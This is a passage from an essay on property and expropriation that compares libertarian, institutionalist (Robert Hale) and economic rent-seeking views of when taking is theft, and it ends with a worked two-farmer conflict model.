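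Nozick reaches this result by using the moralised sense of coercion. Cohen concluded that Nozick "locks himself inside a circle" by defining justice as the absence of restrictions on freedom, and freedom as the absence of violations of rights. We then can't justify these particular rights by saying that they protect freedom, because we need to know what the rights are before we know what freedom is.

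Some libertarians accept the objection. Matt Zwolinski, in *Against Moralized Freedom*, adds that on the moralised definition a justly convicted prisoner in a guarded cell has lost no freedom. Bader, in *Liberty and justice*, points out that defenders of any other system can define freedom in the same way. An egalitarian could define freedom as doing what an equal distribution permits, and say that confiscating a rich man's surplus doesn't restrict his freedom.

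Dominiak replies that Cohen's own view leads to a contradiction. Suppose Giles does force William to walk round. William then expends effort involuntarily, which violates his right to his own labour, so Giles had a duty not to build the fence. But Cohen began by assuming that Giles was at liberty to build it. The weakness in this argument is its assumption that forcing someone always violates his rights. Cohen can reply that Giles forces William to take another route without wronging him.

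Dominiak also quotes a better argument from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. Suppose each farmer sells his neighbour a key to a gate in the fence. Victor can reclaim his payment, because he already had a right to cross, but William can't. Cohen may call both payments forced, but he then needs another principle, one that refers to rights, to explain why only Victor gets his money back. Bader also allows that moralised freedom can be useful for classifying actions, even though it can't justify the rights it relies on. So we can still distinguish production from expropriation despite the circularity, provided we can justify the titles in some other way.

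One option is to start from self-ownership and leave freedom out of the argument, which Zwolinski considers the most consistent reading of Rothbard. This avoids the circularity, but its defenders can no longer use freedom as an independent reason to prefer their system to others. Zwolinski is unwilling to give up that reason. He supports private property because he thinks it helps people run their own lives, and says he would reconsider if it turned out to oppress workers.

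A second difficulty is that owning oneself does not obviously lead to owning anything else. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, observes that markets only pass on titles that already exist, and that every piece of private property was once, or was made from, something nobody owned privately. He asks why the first person to privatise it was not stealing what everyone should have held in common. Nozick had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that people who believe in common ownership also need a theory, since they have to explain why a region's inhabitants jointly own its minerals when people living elsewhere do not. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that both sides have to justify their claims.

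David Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property*, offers the most promising defence of first acquisition. He argues that early appropriators did the hard work of making resources productive, and that latecomers received most of the benefit. Philosophers tend to assume the opposite, that the first people to arrive took the best land for free and left the scraps for everyone else. Schmidtz notes that even the poorest people today can expect to live several decades longer than the English settlers who reached Jamestown in 1607.

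Leaving a resource in the commons does not preserve it either. On some reefs in the Philippines and Tonga, people fish by pouring in bleach, which suffocates the fish and kills the coral. A fisherman who refuses does not save the reef for his children, because somebody else will bleach it. He and his neighbours must be able to keep others out to save it. Schmidtz concludes that when a resource is scarce, the Lockean proviso may require people to appropriate it. In *Enough and as Good*, Kogelmann (2018) draws a related conclusion from a formal model. Left-libertarians would limit each person to an equal share of unclaimed resources, but the looser right-libertarian rule serves left-libertarians' underlying aims better under assumptions that Kogelmann considers plausible.

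The reef example supports a right to exclude, but a village council could exercise that right as well as a private owner could. Schmidtz accepts this and doesn't try to settle which kind of property is best. His argument also brings back the output test, which the libertarian view was supposed to make unnecessary. If we recognise first claims because they make people better off, someone may ask why we shouldn't override them whenever that would make people better off still. Schmidtz answers that good results justify the rules for acquiring things, not each separate act, and he says explicitly that justifying first acquisition does not justify expropriation. But this makes the farmer's title depend on the benefits of a system of rules, whereas Rothbard holds that it depends only on what the farmer did.

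### Titles that began in theft

Even if we accept the libertarian account of first acquisition, few present-day property titles would satisfy it. Lovett (2023), in *Property and non-ideal theory*, argues that history contains so much violence and deceit that no unbroken chain of just transfers connects a first appropriation to anything we now have. Strictly applied, the theory implies that nobody owns anything, so you have no more right to your laptop than a stranger who takes it. Lovett considers this absurd enough to refute the theory in its simple form.

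Rothbard's most radical answer came after a fight over a park in Berkeley. In 1969, people there turned a muddy lot belonging to the University of California into a park, and the authorities cleared it with bayonets and gunfire, killing a bystander. *Massacre at People's Park* (1969), published in the Libertarian Forum, the newsletter Rothbard edited, argued that the university had never rightfully owned the lot because it lived on taxes, and that the park's builders had become the owners by working on it.

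Rothbard gave the general argument in the same issue, in *Confiscation and the Homestead Principle*. If A steals B's horse and C takes it from A, C is no thief. Ideally C would return the horse to B, but even if he keeps it, it is in more deserving hands than A's. Rothbard regarded the state as a gang of thieves with too many victims for anyone to work out what each had lost, so he would give state property to innocent people who were already using it. Students, for example, would get the universities because they had a stronger claim than the faculty, who had lived off state funds.

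Rothbard extended this argument to nominally private companies such as the arms manufacturer General Dynamics. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had suggested nationalising firms that got more than 75% of their revenue from the government, and Rothbard thought 50% was a reasonable cutoff. He also thought that the serfs freed in Russia in 1861 and the freed slaves in America should have received the land they had worked, along with reparations. Someone can therefore believe absolutely in property rights without having to defend existing property.

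Kinsella (2014), in *Rothbard on the Original Sin in Land Titles*, believes that Rothbard moved away from this position within a few years. In 1974 he wrote that existing landowners have a fully moral right to their land unless victims or their heirs can present a specific, proven claim. His later book *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) sets out rules for the different cases. Applied to the landlord in the farmer's valley, they give these results:

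| What people know about the landlord's title | Who owns the field |
|---|---|
| It has no criminal origin | The landlord |
| Nobody can find out whether it has one | The landlord |
| Someone stole the field, but the victim's heirs can't be found, and the landlord was not the thief | The landlord |
| The same, except that the landlord was one of the thieves | The first person to take the field and use it |
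| Someone stole the field, and the victim or his heirs can be found | The victim or his heirs, who owe the landlord nothing |

Rothbard may have changed his mind less than Kinsella suggests. In the Berkeley case, he thought the thief still held the land and nobody could sort out the victims' shares, so the case belongs in the fourth row. He also thought many descendants of slaves could be identified, which would put them in the fifth row. The main change is in emphasis, from confiscating what thieves hold to reassuring people who hold land innocently.

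Under Rothbard's rules, a landlord whose grandfather drove off the previous farmers loses the field if their descendants are still known. He keeps it if his grandfather killed the whole family or burned the village records, so the worse crime leaves him with a better title. Rothbard could say that a court has to stop somewhere when there is nobody left to compensate. That's reasonable as a rule for settling disputes, but it's hard to believe that the landlord has as strong a moral claim to his field as someone who cleared the land himself.

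Nozick dealt with past theft through a principle of rectification, the third part of his theory after acquisition and transfer. He never worked it out in detail, but he considered what a society with little historical information might do. If victims of injustice and their descendants are most likely to be among the worst off, a rough rule might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, though Nozick thought this rule might well be implausible. He said that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but he accepted that past injustices might make a more extensive state necessary for a time.

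Nozick concluded that until someone has worked out what rectification requires in a given society, nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments there, unless rectification clearly could not justify the scheme. His readers often overlook this. Lovett goes further. He revises the historical theory so that people can own things despite the past, and argues that redistribution under the revised theory merely makes the rich pay compensation they already owe. So even if Nozick's theory defines expropriation exactly, we may be unable to use it to say whether a particular transfer is expropriation.

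Kevin Carson, a free-market left-libertarian, thinks that past theft affects wage labour as well as land titles. In *Exploitation and the Political Means*, he agrees with Rothbard that exploitation requires force, but finds that force in the origins of ordinary wage labour. Friedrich Engels had claimed that capitalism would have developed even if everyone had started with the fruits of their own labour and every exchange had been equal. Carson replies that workers came to depend on employers because the state had robbed peasants of their land and suppressed workers' organisations. He adds that a system founded on force remains the state's creation even if it later runs with little direct force, and he doubts that capitalism could have kept running without continued state help.

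Rothbard's follower Hans-Hermann Hoppe accepts, in *Marxist and Austrian Class Analysis*, that a great deal of early capitalist property came from plunder and conquest, and that capitalism was exploitative to that extent. But he denies that employers exploit workers when all the capital comes from honest work and saving. He argues that workers accept less than the full value of their product because they want their wages now, while their employer has to wait until the product sells.

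The mill shows how far Carson and Hoppe disagree. Its owner pays 60 sacks for work that yields 100. Suppose workers would accept 90 sacks today in place of 100 in a year. Waiting then explains 10 sacks of the gap, and closed land might explain the other 30. If the estates came from conquest, the estate owner is an exploiter by Hoppe's definition, because he controls land that neither he nor anyone he dealt with rightfully acquired. That definition does not obviously apply to the mill owner, who has dealt with everyone by contract. Carson would say that the contract itself reflects the robbery. How many of the 30 sacks are plunder depends on what wages would have been without the conquest, which neither writer can observe.

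### Property without a state

Libertarians also make a factual claim when they say that property comes before the state. Lovett collects some anthropological evidence for it. The !Kung, who are hunter-gatherers, recognise rights in tools, and owning a tool can give someone a right to the animal it kills. The !Kung do not accumulate wealth, so it is hard to argue that the rich invented property there to protect their riches. The Yanomamo recognise rights to living space in communal buildings, and every known language has words for ownership. But these examples mostly concern personal belongings and places to live, so they tell us less about farmland and rent.

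Laboratory experiments let researchers vary enforcement directly. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange in Long-Distance Trade* (2008), the economists Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson set up an economy with three goods and three villages. Players could get one of the goods only from abroad, so they needed a network of trade between villages. Some groups started with enforced property rights, while others started with none and could take each other's goods. The groups with a history of unenforced property were worse at forming the personal arrangements that specialisation needs and at using long-distance trade. This result counts against the view that people readily create secure property by themselves. It does not show that they need a state, since a private association could in principle provide the same protection.

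The best-known field evidence comes from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who studied cattle disputes in rural Shasta County, California, and described them in *Order without Law* (1991). In "closed range" areas, a rancher was liable for damage when his cattle strayed onto a neighbour's land, but in "open range" areas he usually was not liable if the land was unfenced. Ellickson found that neighbours mostly ignored the legal rule, rather than bargaining around it as economists would expect, and followed their own norm that a rancher should control his animals wherever he lived. They kept rough mental accounts of favours and damage, and hardly ever hired lawyers.

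The ranchers Ellickson studied developed rules about trespass without help from the state, but they already had legal titles to their land and could use the county's courts if they needed to. His study therefore shows that neighbours can settle the details of property among themselves, but not that they could establish it from nothing.

They still relied on enforcement. A rancher who ignored complaints could expect his neighbours to gossip about him and then threaten him, and eventually one might injure or kill a straying animal. Local people generally accepted this as a last resort, although the law usually did not. On open range, the law treated shooting a neighbour's bull as destroying his property, even though the local norm treated it as defending one's own.

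## The institutionalist view: the law decides what counts as taking

Institutionalists think every accusation of taking depends on a set of rules. When a Shasta County rancher shot his neighbour's stray bull, for example, nobody could say who took what from whom without rules about who owned the bull and the pasture, and what each owner was allowed to do. In a modern country those rules are mostly law.

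The English legal reformer Jeremy Bentham, in *Principles of the Civil Code*, held that property and law arise together. He reasoned that the law can't create a right for one person without placing a matching burden on somebody else. A farmer's right to his field consists largely of everyone else's duty to keep off it. Without that duty, he may hold the field for as long as he can defend it, but on Bentham's view he doesn't own it.

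Kant allowed that people could acquire things before there was a state, though only provisionally. Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* explains why Kant thought they still needed a public authority. Freedom, for Kant, means independence from other people's choices, so a slave with a kind master and plenty of options is still unfree. Suppose two farmers honestly disagree about the boundary between their fields. Without a judge, the stronger farmer's opinion prevails, and the other has to live by his neighbour's choice even though neither is a thief. Libertarians can answer that the two could go to an arbitrator they both trust. But if one refuses, somebody has to impose an arbitrator on him, which again subjects him to another person's choice.

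### What the state does when it protects a barn

Robert Hale, a lawyer and economist at Columbia University, developed the institutionalist view in much more detail. His 1923 article reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and to perform a few other tasks, such as enforcing contracts and preventing fraud. Carver believed that when a government protects property, it only prevents non-owners from using force against owners.

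Hale thought any lawyer could have corrected him. Dan, who arrived in the valley after others had taken all the fields, walks into an unlocked barn and eats a handful of grain. He has hurt nobody and broken nothing, yet the sheriff may drag him out, and the sheriff would then be the first to use force. A libertarian would call Dan the aggressor, but only after deciding that the grain belongs to someone else. Some libertarians see this difficulty. *Why Have Property At All?* (Bruenig, 2015) quotes an earlier paper by Zwolinski, who writes that a man who fences off open land and threatens anyone who walks on it certainly appears to be the one initiating force.

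The sheriff keeps Dan away from the grain only for as long as the owner wishes, so the owner can demand something in return for letting him have it. Hale gives a trivial example, paying five cents for permission to eat a bag of peanuts, and a serious one, doing disagreeable work for a low wage. In both cases the non-owner does something he would rather not do, because the law has helped to make the alternative worse.

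How much worse depends on his other options, which Hale goes through. Dan has to eat. No law forbids eating in general, but the law forbids Dan to eat any loaf in the valley unless its owner agrees. He could grow his own food, but only if the owner of a field let him use it. He could make things and sell them, but he would need tools and machines, and their owners usually let people use them only if they give up any claim to the product. So Dan goes to work for an employer. Nobody has ordered him to, and each owner may wish him well, but Hale concludes that the law of property has coerced him into wage work.

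Hunger would make Dan work even if he had the valley to himself, but then he wouldn't have to follow anyone's orders. Hale distinguishes the pressure of nature from the pressure of another person's will. A slave owner who feeds his slaves well does so because hungry people work badly, while an employer who pays high wages often does so because his workers would otherwise leave.

Workers can therefore put pressure on their employers too. If Dan could stay fit for work on 40 sacks a year and the mill pays him 60, Hale would attribute the other 20 either to the employer's generosity and sense of obligation or to the fear that Dan will quit. The law did not give Dan the power to withhold his labour, though it could punish him for using that power. Customers also put pressure on the mill by withholding money that the law protects as theirs.

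Hale's general theory is that "Income is the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons." People can threaten to stop working, to spend their money instead of investing it, to have the government lock up their land or machines, or to stay out of a risky business. In his view, they earn wages, interest, rent and profits for not carrying out these threats.

Production is hard to separate from pressure because the same number can measure both a worker's contribution and the strength of her threat to leave. Suppose a mill produces 100 sacks of flour a week with a skilled miller and 70 with a novice. Carver would say that the skilled miller's productivity, compared with the novice's, is 30 sacks. Hale points out that 30 sacks is also the damage she can do by leaving, which is why the owner pays her more.

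### Coercion without blame

Most people would hesitate to call the miller's wages coercive, which Hale expected and attributed to the word's stigma. He looked for a distinction that would exempt ordinary bargaining and didn't find one.

We might distinguish coercion from trade by saying that coercers threaten to do harm while traders promise to do good, but this seems to depend on what duties they already have. Suppose a driver tells a pedestrian that, for a thousand dollars, he will take care to brake when they meet on the road. He is offering to do something helpful, yet most people would call this a threat because he already has a duty to brake. So perhaps coercion means demanding payment for doing one's duty. If we mean legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, so it is pointless to ask whether a particular system does. If we mean moral duty, we have to decide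 that the pressure is wrong before we can call it coercive, so we can't then condemn it for being coercive. Cohen later made much the same objection to Nozick.

Hale therefore used the word "coercion" without implying blame. In his sense, a strike, a landlord's rent, a shopkeeper's price and a tax are all coercive. Whether an owner has provided a service affects whether his income is justified, but he collects it by coercion either way. Hale noticed that people who would never take away a worker's right to quit still resent hearing high wages called coercive. He thought they would stop treating the word as an accusation if they realised how many incomes depend on private coercion.

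Hale applied the same reasoning to reform. Suppose the law takes control of a mill from its owner and gives it to officials, or to an organisation that the workers elect. Dan can still use the mill only on somebody's terms. Hale held that the change would transfer the constraining power to different people, without increasing or reducing the constraint that the government backs. The owner therefore can't object that the reform introduces coercion into a free arrangement, and the reformers can't defend it as abolishing coercion. *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* makes a similar point about the years before wartime controls. The government did not yet ration coffee and gasoline, but freedom of contract involved more coercion, and the law played a larger part, than most people realised.

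Hale compared taxing very high incomes to making change on a streetcar. One passenger pays a five-cent fare with a five-dollar bill, and another pays with a dime. The conductor gives the first $4.95 and the second five cents, which would look unfair to someone who saw only the change. Hale thought that people make a similar mistake when they find it monstrous to tax an income of $10,000,000 by $9,990,000 and an income of $10,000 by nothing. They look only at the tax and forget that both incomes depend on legal arrangements. He meant this only for incomes that do not encourage production, and he allowed that something else might justify the gap. Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel later developed a related argument about taxes in general.

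The comparison assumes that the rich man got his income from the government, as the conductor got the bill from the passenger. Hale had shown that the government enforces the rich man's claims, which isn't quite the same. A guard who protects a vault enables the owner to keep its contents, but the guard did not put them there, and we would not normally say that he may take them back as change. An institutionalist can reply that the law also decided who owns the contents. That reply is strong if the vault contains title deeds to land, but weaker if it contains grain the owner grew himself.

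### The price of water

Hale had an ally in John R. Commons, a leader of institutional economics. In *Legal Foundations of Capitalism* (1924), Commons described property as a power to withhold from others what they need but do not own. This explains why Nock's noblemen in the Carolinas couldn't collect rent until settlers arrived who needed their land. Commons cited two of Hale's articles in the book, and they occasionally corresponded.

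Hale specialized in the regulation of public utilities, such as water and gas companies, where courts had to decide whether a government was taking property. Under the rule in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), a utility was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of its property, and a regulator who allowed it less was confiscating that property. Hale became one of the rule's best-known critics.

Suppose a water company earns $100,000 a year. If investors are content with a 5% return, they will pay $2 million for it. A regulator then orders the company to lower its prices, and its earnings fall to $50,000. Investors will now pay only $1 million, but the company still earns 5% of its value. We can't tell from the property's value whether the regulator has taken $1 million from the owners, because that value depends on the prices the regulator allows. A court first has to decide what the company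 was entitled to charge.

The court could avoid the circle by valuing the company at what the owners spent on pipes and pumps. That would give a definite and perhaps sensible answer, but the court would have chosen a rule about what investors are entitled to rather than found it in the facts. Three Supreme Court justices cited Hale's work on valuation approvingly in a 1942 opinion. The same question about entitlement arises in the case of Bastiat's tailor, who paid extra for French cloth.

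Hale scattered his theory over many articles, and later scholars had to put it together. Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, finds two main claims in it. The first is that an economy is a system of mutual coercion, in which what people get depends on how much pressure they can exert. The second is that legal and economic processes can't be separated, because the law shapes how much each person can exert. Barbara Fried, in *The Progressive Assault on Laissez Faire* (1998), reconstructs Hale's case as an attack on the two ideas that defenders of free markets relied on, liberty and property. He thought neither could set the limits of government, because each needs a prior decision about who may do what to whom. Fried also connects this argument to his interest in rent and other surplus income, meaning payments beyond what it takes to get people to work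 or invest.

Samuels warns that readers find it almost impossible to use "coercion" unemotionally, even though Hale's concept was completely neutral. He adds that Hale often mixed his own value judgments into his analysis, so a description of what the law does could look like a mandate for the government to do more.

### The revival on the left and the right

Hale is popular again among people who disagree about much else. On the left, scholars in the law and political economy movement use him against the idea that markets run by themselves until a government interferes. Britton Purdy et al., in *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), say that for Hale people conduct every bargain in the spirit of the strike and the lockout. They want lawyers to ask who has power in a bargain and why. A person with no savings, for example, may have to accept a poor offer to stay alive, while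 the beneficiary of a trust can turn it down and do nothing. They cite a 2017 survey in which four in ten American adults either could not have met an unexpected $400 expense or would have had to borrow or sell something to meet it.

On the right, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argues that a government that declines to act has still taken a side. According to a critical review in National Review, *‘Who Decides?’ We Do, through Our Institutions* (2022), he reasons that when the state leaves a question alone, other people decide it and can call on the law to protect their decisions. His examples are landlords, corporate personnel departments and social media monopolies. The reviewer remarks that he leaves out parents, churches and private schools, whose decisions the law also protects.

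According to The Austrian's *Non Amo Te, Ahmari*, Vermeule introduced Hale's work to the journalist Sohrab Ahmari, author of *Tyranny, Inc.* (2023). The theologian Peter Leithart calls Hale's 1923 essay the theoretical heart of Ahmari's analysis. Ahmari's central claim, as quoted in Reason, is that private tyranny lets "the asset-owning few" subject people without assets to "pervasive coercion". He proposes strong labour unions as the remedy.

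Hale would have agreed that workers face pervasive coercion, but he would have added that owners and customers do too, and that saying so is not in itself a criticism. Ahmari does mean it as a criticism when he calls the coercion "tyranny." He also argues that an employer can usually find another worker or live on other income, while the worker needs a job to survive. That may be a good reason to worry about the bargain, but it depends on how unequal the pressure is. Hale's finding that both sides are under pressure doesn't show that the pressure is unequal.

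The legal philosopher Liam Murphy doubts that disputes over the word "coercion" can be resolved. Cato Unbound's *Extra-Legal Institutions and Classical Liberal “Liberty”* (2007) quotes his observation that people disagree about what counts as coercion along exactly the lines that divide them politically. He therefore thinks there is no right answer to which is coercive, a labour contract below the minimum wage or the law that forbids it.

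### Jewellers and kidneys

Hale had written that a customer can coerce a retailer by threatening to deny him money. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought this confused two entirely different things. In a review carried by Mises Daily, he replied that millions of people threaten the jewellers of Fifth Avenue in this way and receive no necklaces, whereas a man with a gun gets what he asks for.

Hale can explain part of the difference between the gunman and the customer as a matter of degree. A customer who will pay only $5 for a $1,000 necklace threatens the jeweller with the loss of only $5, so the jeweller doesn't give in. But another difference doesn't depend on amounts. The jeweller would be better off if the gunman had never existed, but no better off without the customer. Similarly, a miller who quits leaves the mill about where it would have been if she had never come, while an arsonist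 leaves it worse off. Hale could correctly reply that the law helped to put the jeweller in his starting position, with a full display case and a policeman outside, but only the gunman makes him worse off from there.

Zwolinski raises two further objections in *Are Markets Coercive?*, which *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* published in May 2026. In the first, a patient will die without a new kidney, and his healthy neighbour refuses to give one. The patient needs something that another person controls. The law forbids him to take it, even if a surgeon could remove it painlessly while the neighbour slept, and only the neighbour can lift the prohibition. Every step of Hale's argument about the barn applies to the kidney. Zwolinski concludes that, on Hale's argument, refusing to donate must count as coercing the patient, and he regards this as close to a refutation.

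A follower of Hale might first object that only the law coerces the patient into leaving the kidney alone. Hale's owners coerce people by setting terms, and a neighbour who simply refuses has set none. If the neighbour demanded the patient's house in exchange, he would be coercing the patient too. This correction helps only a little, because laws against cutting people open would still be coercive.

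The better reply is to accept the conclusion. It sounds absurd because we hear it as an accusation against the neighbour, but Hale does not mean it as one. The law does use force to keep the patient from something he needs, and nearly everyone thinks it should.

But this reply also creates a difficulty for Hale's modern admirers. If the law can be coercive and still right to protect a kidney, the same can be true of a field, so we need some other reason to protect one more firmly than the other. There are reasons to protect the kidney more firmly. Taking it means injuring someone, and everyone has a body to protect, while a rule that protects fields gives Dan nothing except a duty to keep out. A libertarian will answer that the farmer put his own labour into the field. Hale's account of coercion doesn't help us choose between these arguments.

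Zwolinski also objects that a concept that applies everywhere can't pick out the arrangements worth criticising. Hale's remarks about reform make this problem worse. He wrote that handing the mill to officials only moves coercion around, and that neither communism nor Carver's scheme involves less coercion than the other. If he is right, the total amount of coercion seems never to change, and we can't use it to rank societies, even to put a free one above a tyranny.

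Hale had part of an answer, because he also used "freedom" to mean the power to act on one's wishes. Traffic police constrain drivers, but they also clear the road, so most people can travel more easily than they could without them. Hale thought we could compare societies by how much of this power they give people, and that the result would depend on the facts of each case.

Hale's own account of wages also suggests that coercion comes in degrees. He wrote that an employer's threat to withhold pay works in proportion to how hard it is to find another job. If so, a worker in a town with one mill is under more pressure than a worker in a town with ten, and changing the law so that Dan could get a field would reduce what any employer could make him do. Hale's claim about the mill is therefore plausible only in the narrow sense that changing who gives the orders leaves in place the legal duty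 to obey somebody. He offered no unit for adding up coercion, and he had no grounds for saying that every reform leaves the total unchanged.

Britton Purdy et al. propose one way to rank degrees of coercion. People can win someone's agreement by threatening violence, by threatening to withhold economic opportunity, perhaps even basic necessities, or by offering cooperation that helps the other person flourish. The law at least nominally forbids violence and treats cooperation as the ideal, but most bargaining relies on threats to withhold. Guaranteeing people's basic needs would make more bargains cooperative. Zwolinski also keeps the descriptive sense of coercion and grades it by how much it should worry us, so he and the Haleans are closer than their quarrel suggests. They disagree mainly about how many ordinary markets are free of worrying coercion.

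### Takings that an institutionalist can condemn

Hale was right that a government takes part in every legally protected holding of property, not only when it taxes or regulates. A government must therefore justify protecting the landlord's field, just as it would have to justify dividing the field up.

Some takings are worse than others, even though the law could have assigned everything differently. Some people deny this, and slavery is the clearest counterexample to their view. Where slavery was legal, a slave who escaped was taking his master's property, and a man who helped him was an accomplice. If the law alone decided what counts as taking, we could say nothing more. But we can say that the master had a legal title and that the law was wrong to give it to him, because of what it did to the slave. That judgment relies on a standard outside the law, but the standard needn't be a theory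 of natural property. It could be that nobody may hold another person at his mercy, which is close to Kant's idea of freedom.

Bentham shows that an institutionalist can also treat theft as worse than an unequal distribution. He noted that the person who cultivated the land owned it in America, rented it in England, was tied to it in Hungary and was a slave in Russia. Although he thought the law had created all these arrangements, he told legislators to maintain whatever distribution already existed, for the sake of security. People plan their lives around what they expect to keep. A thief upsets those plans, and so does a government that seizes fields without warning, but a tax known in advance upsets them much less.

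This gives institutionalists a usable definition of expropriation as the defeat of expectations that the law has encouraged. Its weakness is that it protects bad expectations along with good ones, such as the Russian landowner's expectation of keeping his slaves. Bentham wanted slavery to end gradually, which eases the conflict for the owner but keeps the slaves in bondage longer.

Hale accepted that expectations matter, but he noticed that the law protects them unevenly. Someone who paid the full market price for a right to collect income has a better claim to sympathy than someone who got it for nothing. But a worker who loses his job, or a craftsman whose expensive training becomes useless, may suffer as much as any owner who loses property, and the law of Hale's time did not protect them as it protected owners. He also pointed out that no government could guarantee all expectations at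 once. Protecting railroad investors may mean letting the railroad charge more, which reduces the value of the shippers' property.

Hale sorted incomes mainly by whether they encourage anyone to produce. He thought many unequal incomes did, in ways that benefited people other than those who received them, and he was willing to leave those alone. Rent from bare urban land did not encourage production, since a tax on it would not reduce the amount of land. Interest was harder to classify, because some people would save even at a lower rate. Hale thought that if a government shifted some industry from making books to making soap, there might be a net gain or a net loss, and that officials would be working "pretty much in the dark" until economists found a way to measure changes in human satisfaction.

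## The economists' view: judging by what an activity does to total wealth

Hale sorted incomes by whether they encourage anyone to produce. Many economists judge activities in a similar way, by the output test, hoping to avoid the dispute over who owns what.

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating goods others produced. For decades, economists mostly studied production. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer studies appropriation. He compares the choice to a race, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping an opponent.

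### What a theft costs

In the 1950s and 1960s, economists tried to measure the harm done by monopolies and tariffs. They counted the loss from purchases that high prices discouraged, but not the extra money buyers paid, since the seller gained whatever the buyer lost. The estimated losses were tiny. One put the loss from monopoly in the United States in 1929 at 0.07% of national product. The economist Robert Mundell warned in 1962 that unless theorists re-examined their tools, someone would conclude that "economics has ceased to be important".

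Gordon Tullock quoted this warning at the start of his 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. He thought the usual accounting left out a large cost, which is easiest to see in theft. When a thief takes 30 sacks, the farmer's loss equals the thief's gain. But suppose the thief could have grown 10 sacks in the time he spent stealing, and the farmer had already spent 15 sacks on a stronger door and a dog. The valley is then 25 sacks poorer. Bastiat had claimed that plunder always destroys wealth, and this is one way it can do so even when nothing is damaged or spilled. The farmer's 15 sacks are spent even if the dog keeps every thief away.

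Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, applies the same reasoning to monopoly. If a firm could earn $100 by getting rid of its competitors, it will spend up to $99, perhaps on persuading the government to keep them out. If it spends the full $99, its accounts will show a profit of only $1. Consumers may also spend money trying to stop it.

### Competing for privileges

Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974). A rent in this sense is income beyond what the recipient could earn elsewhere, and rent-seeking is spending resources to get it through a privilege.

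Krueger's main case was the import licence. In a simple example, a government issues 10 licences by lottery among everyone who has set up as a trader. A trader with a licence earns 300 sacks a year, a trader without one earns nothing, and a farmer earns 100. People leave their farms until there are 30 traders, because each then has a one-in-three chance of 300 sacks, which is no better than farming. The 20 traders without licences would have grown 2,000 sacks as farmers. The rents from the licences also total 2,000 sacks, since each of the 10 holders earns 200 more than a farmer. Krueger showed that the value of the rents generally equals the value of the wasted labour at current wages, though it overstates the lost harvest if each extra farmer would add less than the last.

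In practice, people competed for licences in less obvious ways. Where officials allocated licences according to factory capacity, owners had a reason to build factories they didn't need. Bribes can waste resources as well as transfer money. If they make official posts lucrative, people will spend years getting the degrees they need for those posts, and may stay unemployed while they wait for an opening.

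Krueger estimated that total rents came to 7.3% of India's national income in 1964. In Turkey, import licences alone were worth about 15% of national product in 1968. In *Rent Seeking in India* (1984), Mohammad and Whalley put the cost at between 30% and 45% of India's national product, using data for 1980–81. These figures measure the value of the privileges, so they equal the waste only if people spend as much competing for the privileges as they are worth. Krueger thought it would be surprising if nobody competed for such large prizes, but she admitted that the amount of competition was hard to observe.

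Her model implies, awkwardly for the output test, that blatant favouritism can score better than a fair lottery. If a minister gives all 10 licences to his cousins, and nobody else has a chance of getting one, the 20 unlucky traders stay on their farms and the valley keeps their 2,000 sacks. Krueger accepted that a country would generally have a higher real income with a single monopoly importer than with open competition for licences, though that income might not be better distributed.

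Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, extends the idea to people's choice of career. He defines entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious in finding ways to increase their own wealth, power and prestige. Some do it productively, by introducing a new product or a cheaper method. Others are unproductive, such as the first lawyer to discover a legal manoeuvre that diverts other people's income to his client. Others are destructive, because they hinder production. Baumol hypothesises that every society has entrepreneurs, and that the "rules of the game", meaning the rewards attached to different activities, largely determine which kind they become.

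Baumol's first example is ancient Rome, where a man of rank could respectably get rich from land, moneylending or public office. Such men largely left trade and industry to former slaves. Cicero governed Cilicia for a term and came home with 2.2 million sesterces, more than three times what he once described as a luxurious annual income, and he was considered honest. His profits were lawful, so they pass the title test in its legal sense, but Baumol can still say that Rome was directing its talent to the wrong places. Baumol thought this might help explain why the Romans made so little use of the inventions they had, though he offered his history as illustration rather than proof.

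### Two farmers and their spears

Hirshleifer and another economist, Stergios Skaperdas, built models in which everyone chooses how much to produce and how much to fight. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out the basic version. Here it is with two farmers, Ann and Ben, who live in a valley without a sheriff:

- Each has 100 units of effort to divide between farming and arms.
- Each unit of farming yields one sack of grain.
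- The whole harvest is up for grabs, and each farmer's share of it equals his or her share of all the arms. If neither has any arms, they split it equally.

If Ann spends *a* on arms and Ben spends *b*, the harvest is 200 − *a* − *b*, and Ann receives

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × (200 − *a* − *b*) = 200*a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*.

On the right-hand side, arms bring Ann a larger share of 200 sacks, and each unit uses up one of her sacks. Differentiating shows that a small increase in arms brings her 200*b* / (*a* + *b*)² sacks per unit. She keeps arming until this gain falls to one sack, when 200*b* = (*a* + *b*)². Ben faces the same problem, so he stops when 200*a* = (*a* + *b*)². Both equations hold only if *a* = *b*. Substituting gives 200*a* = 4*a*², so *a* = 50.

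Each farmer therefore spends 50 on arms and 50 on farming. The harvest falls from 200 sacks to 100, and each gets 50 instead of 100. Neither can do better by changing only their own spending. If Ann cuts her arms to 40 while Ben keeps his 50, she gets about 48.9 sacks, and if she raises them to 60 she gets about 49.1. Both would be better off without arms, but if Ben gave his up, Ann could take the whole harvest of 199 sacks by spending a single unit on arms.

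They need not fight. Skaperdas points out that the shares can also describe a settlement that both accept because each knows what a war would bring. The valley could be perfectly peaceful even though they put half of their effort into spears.

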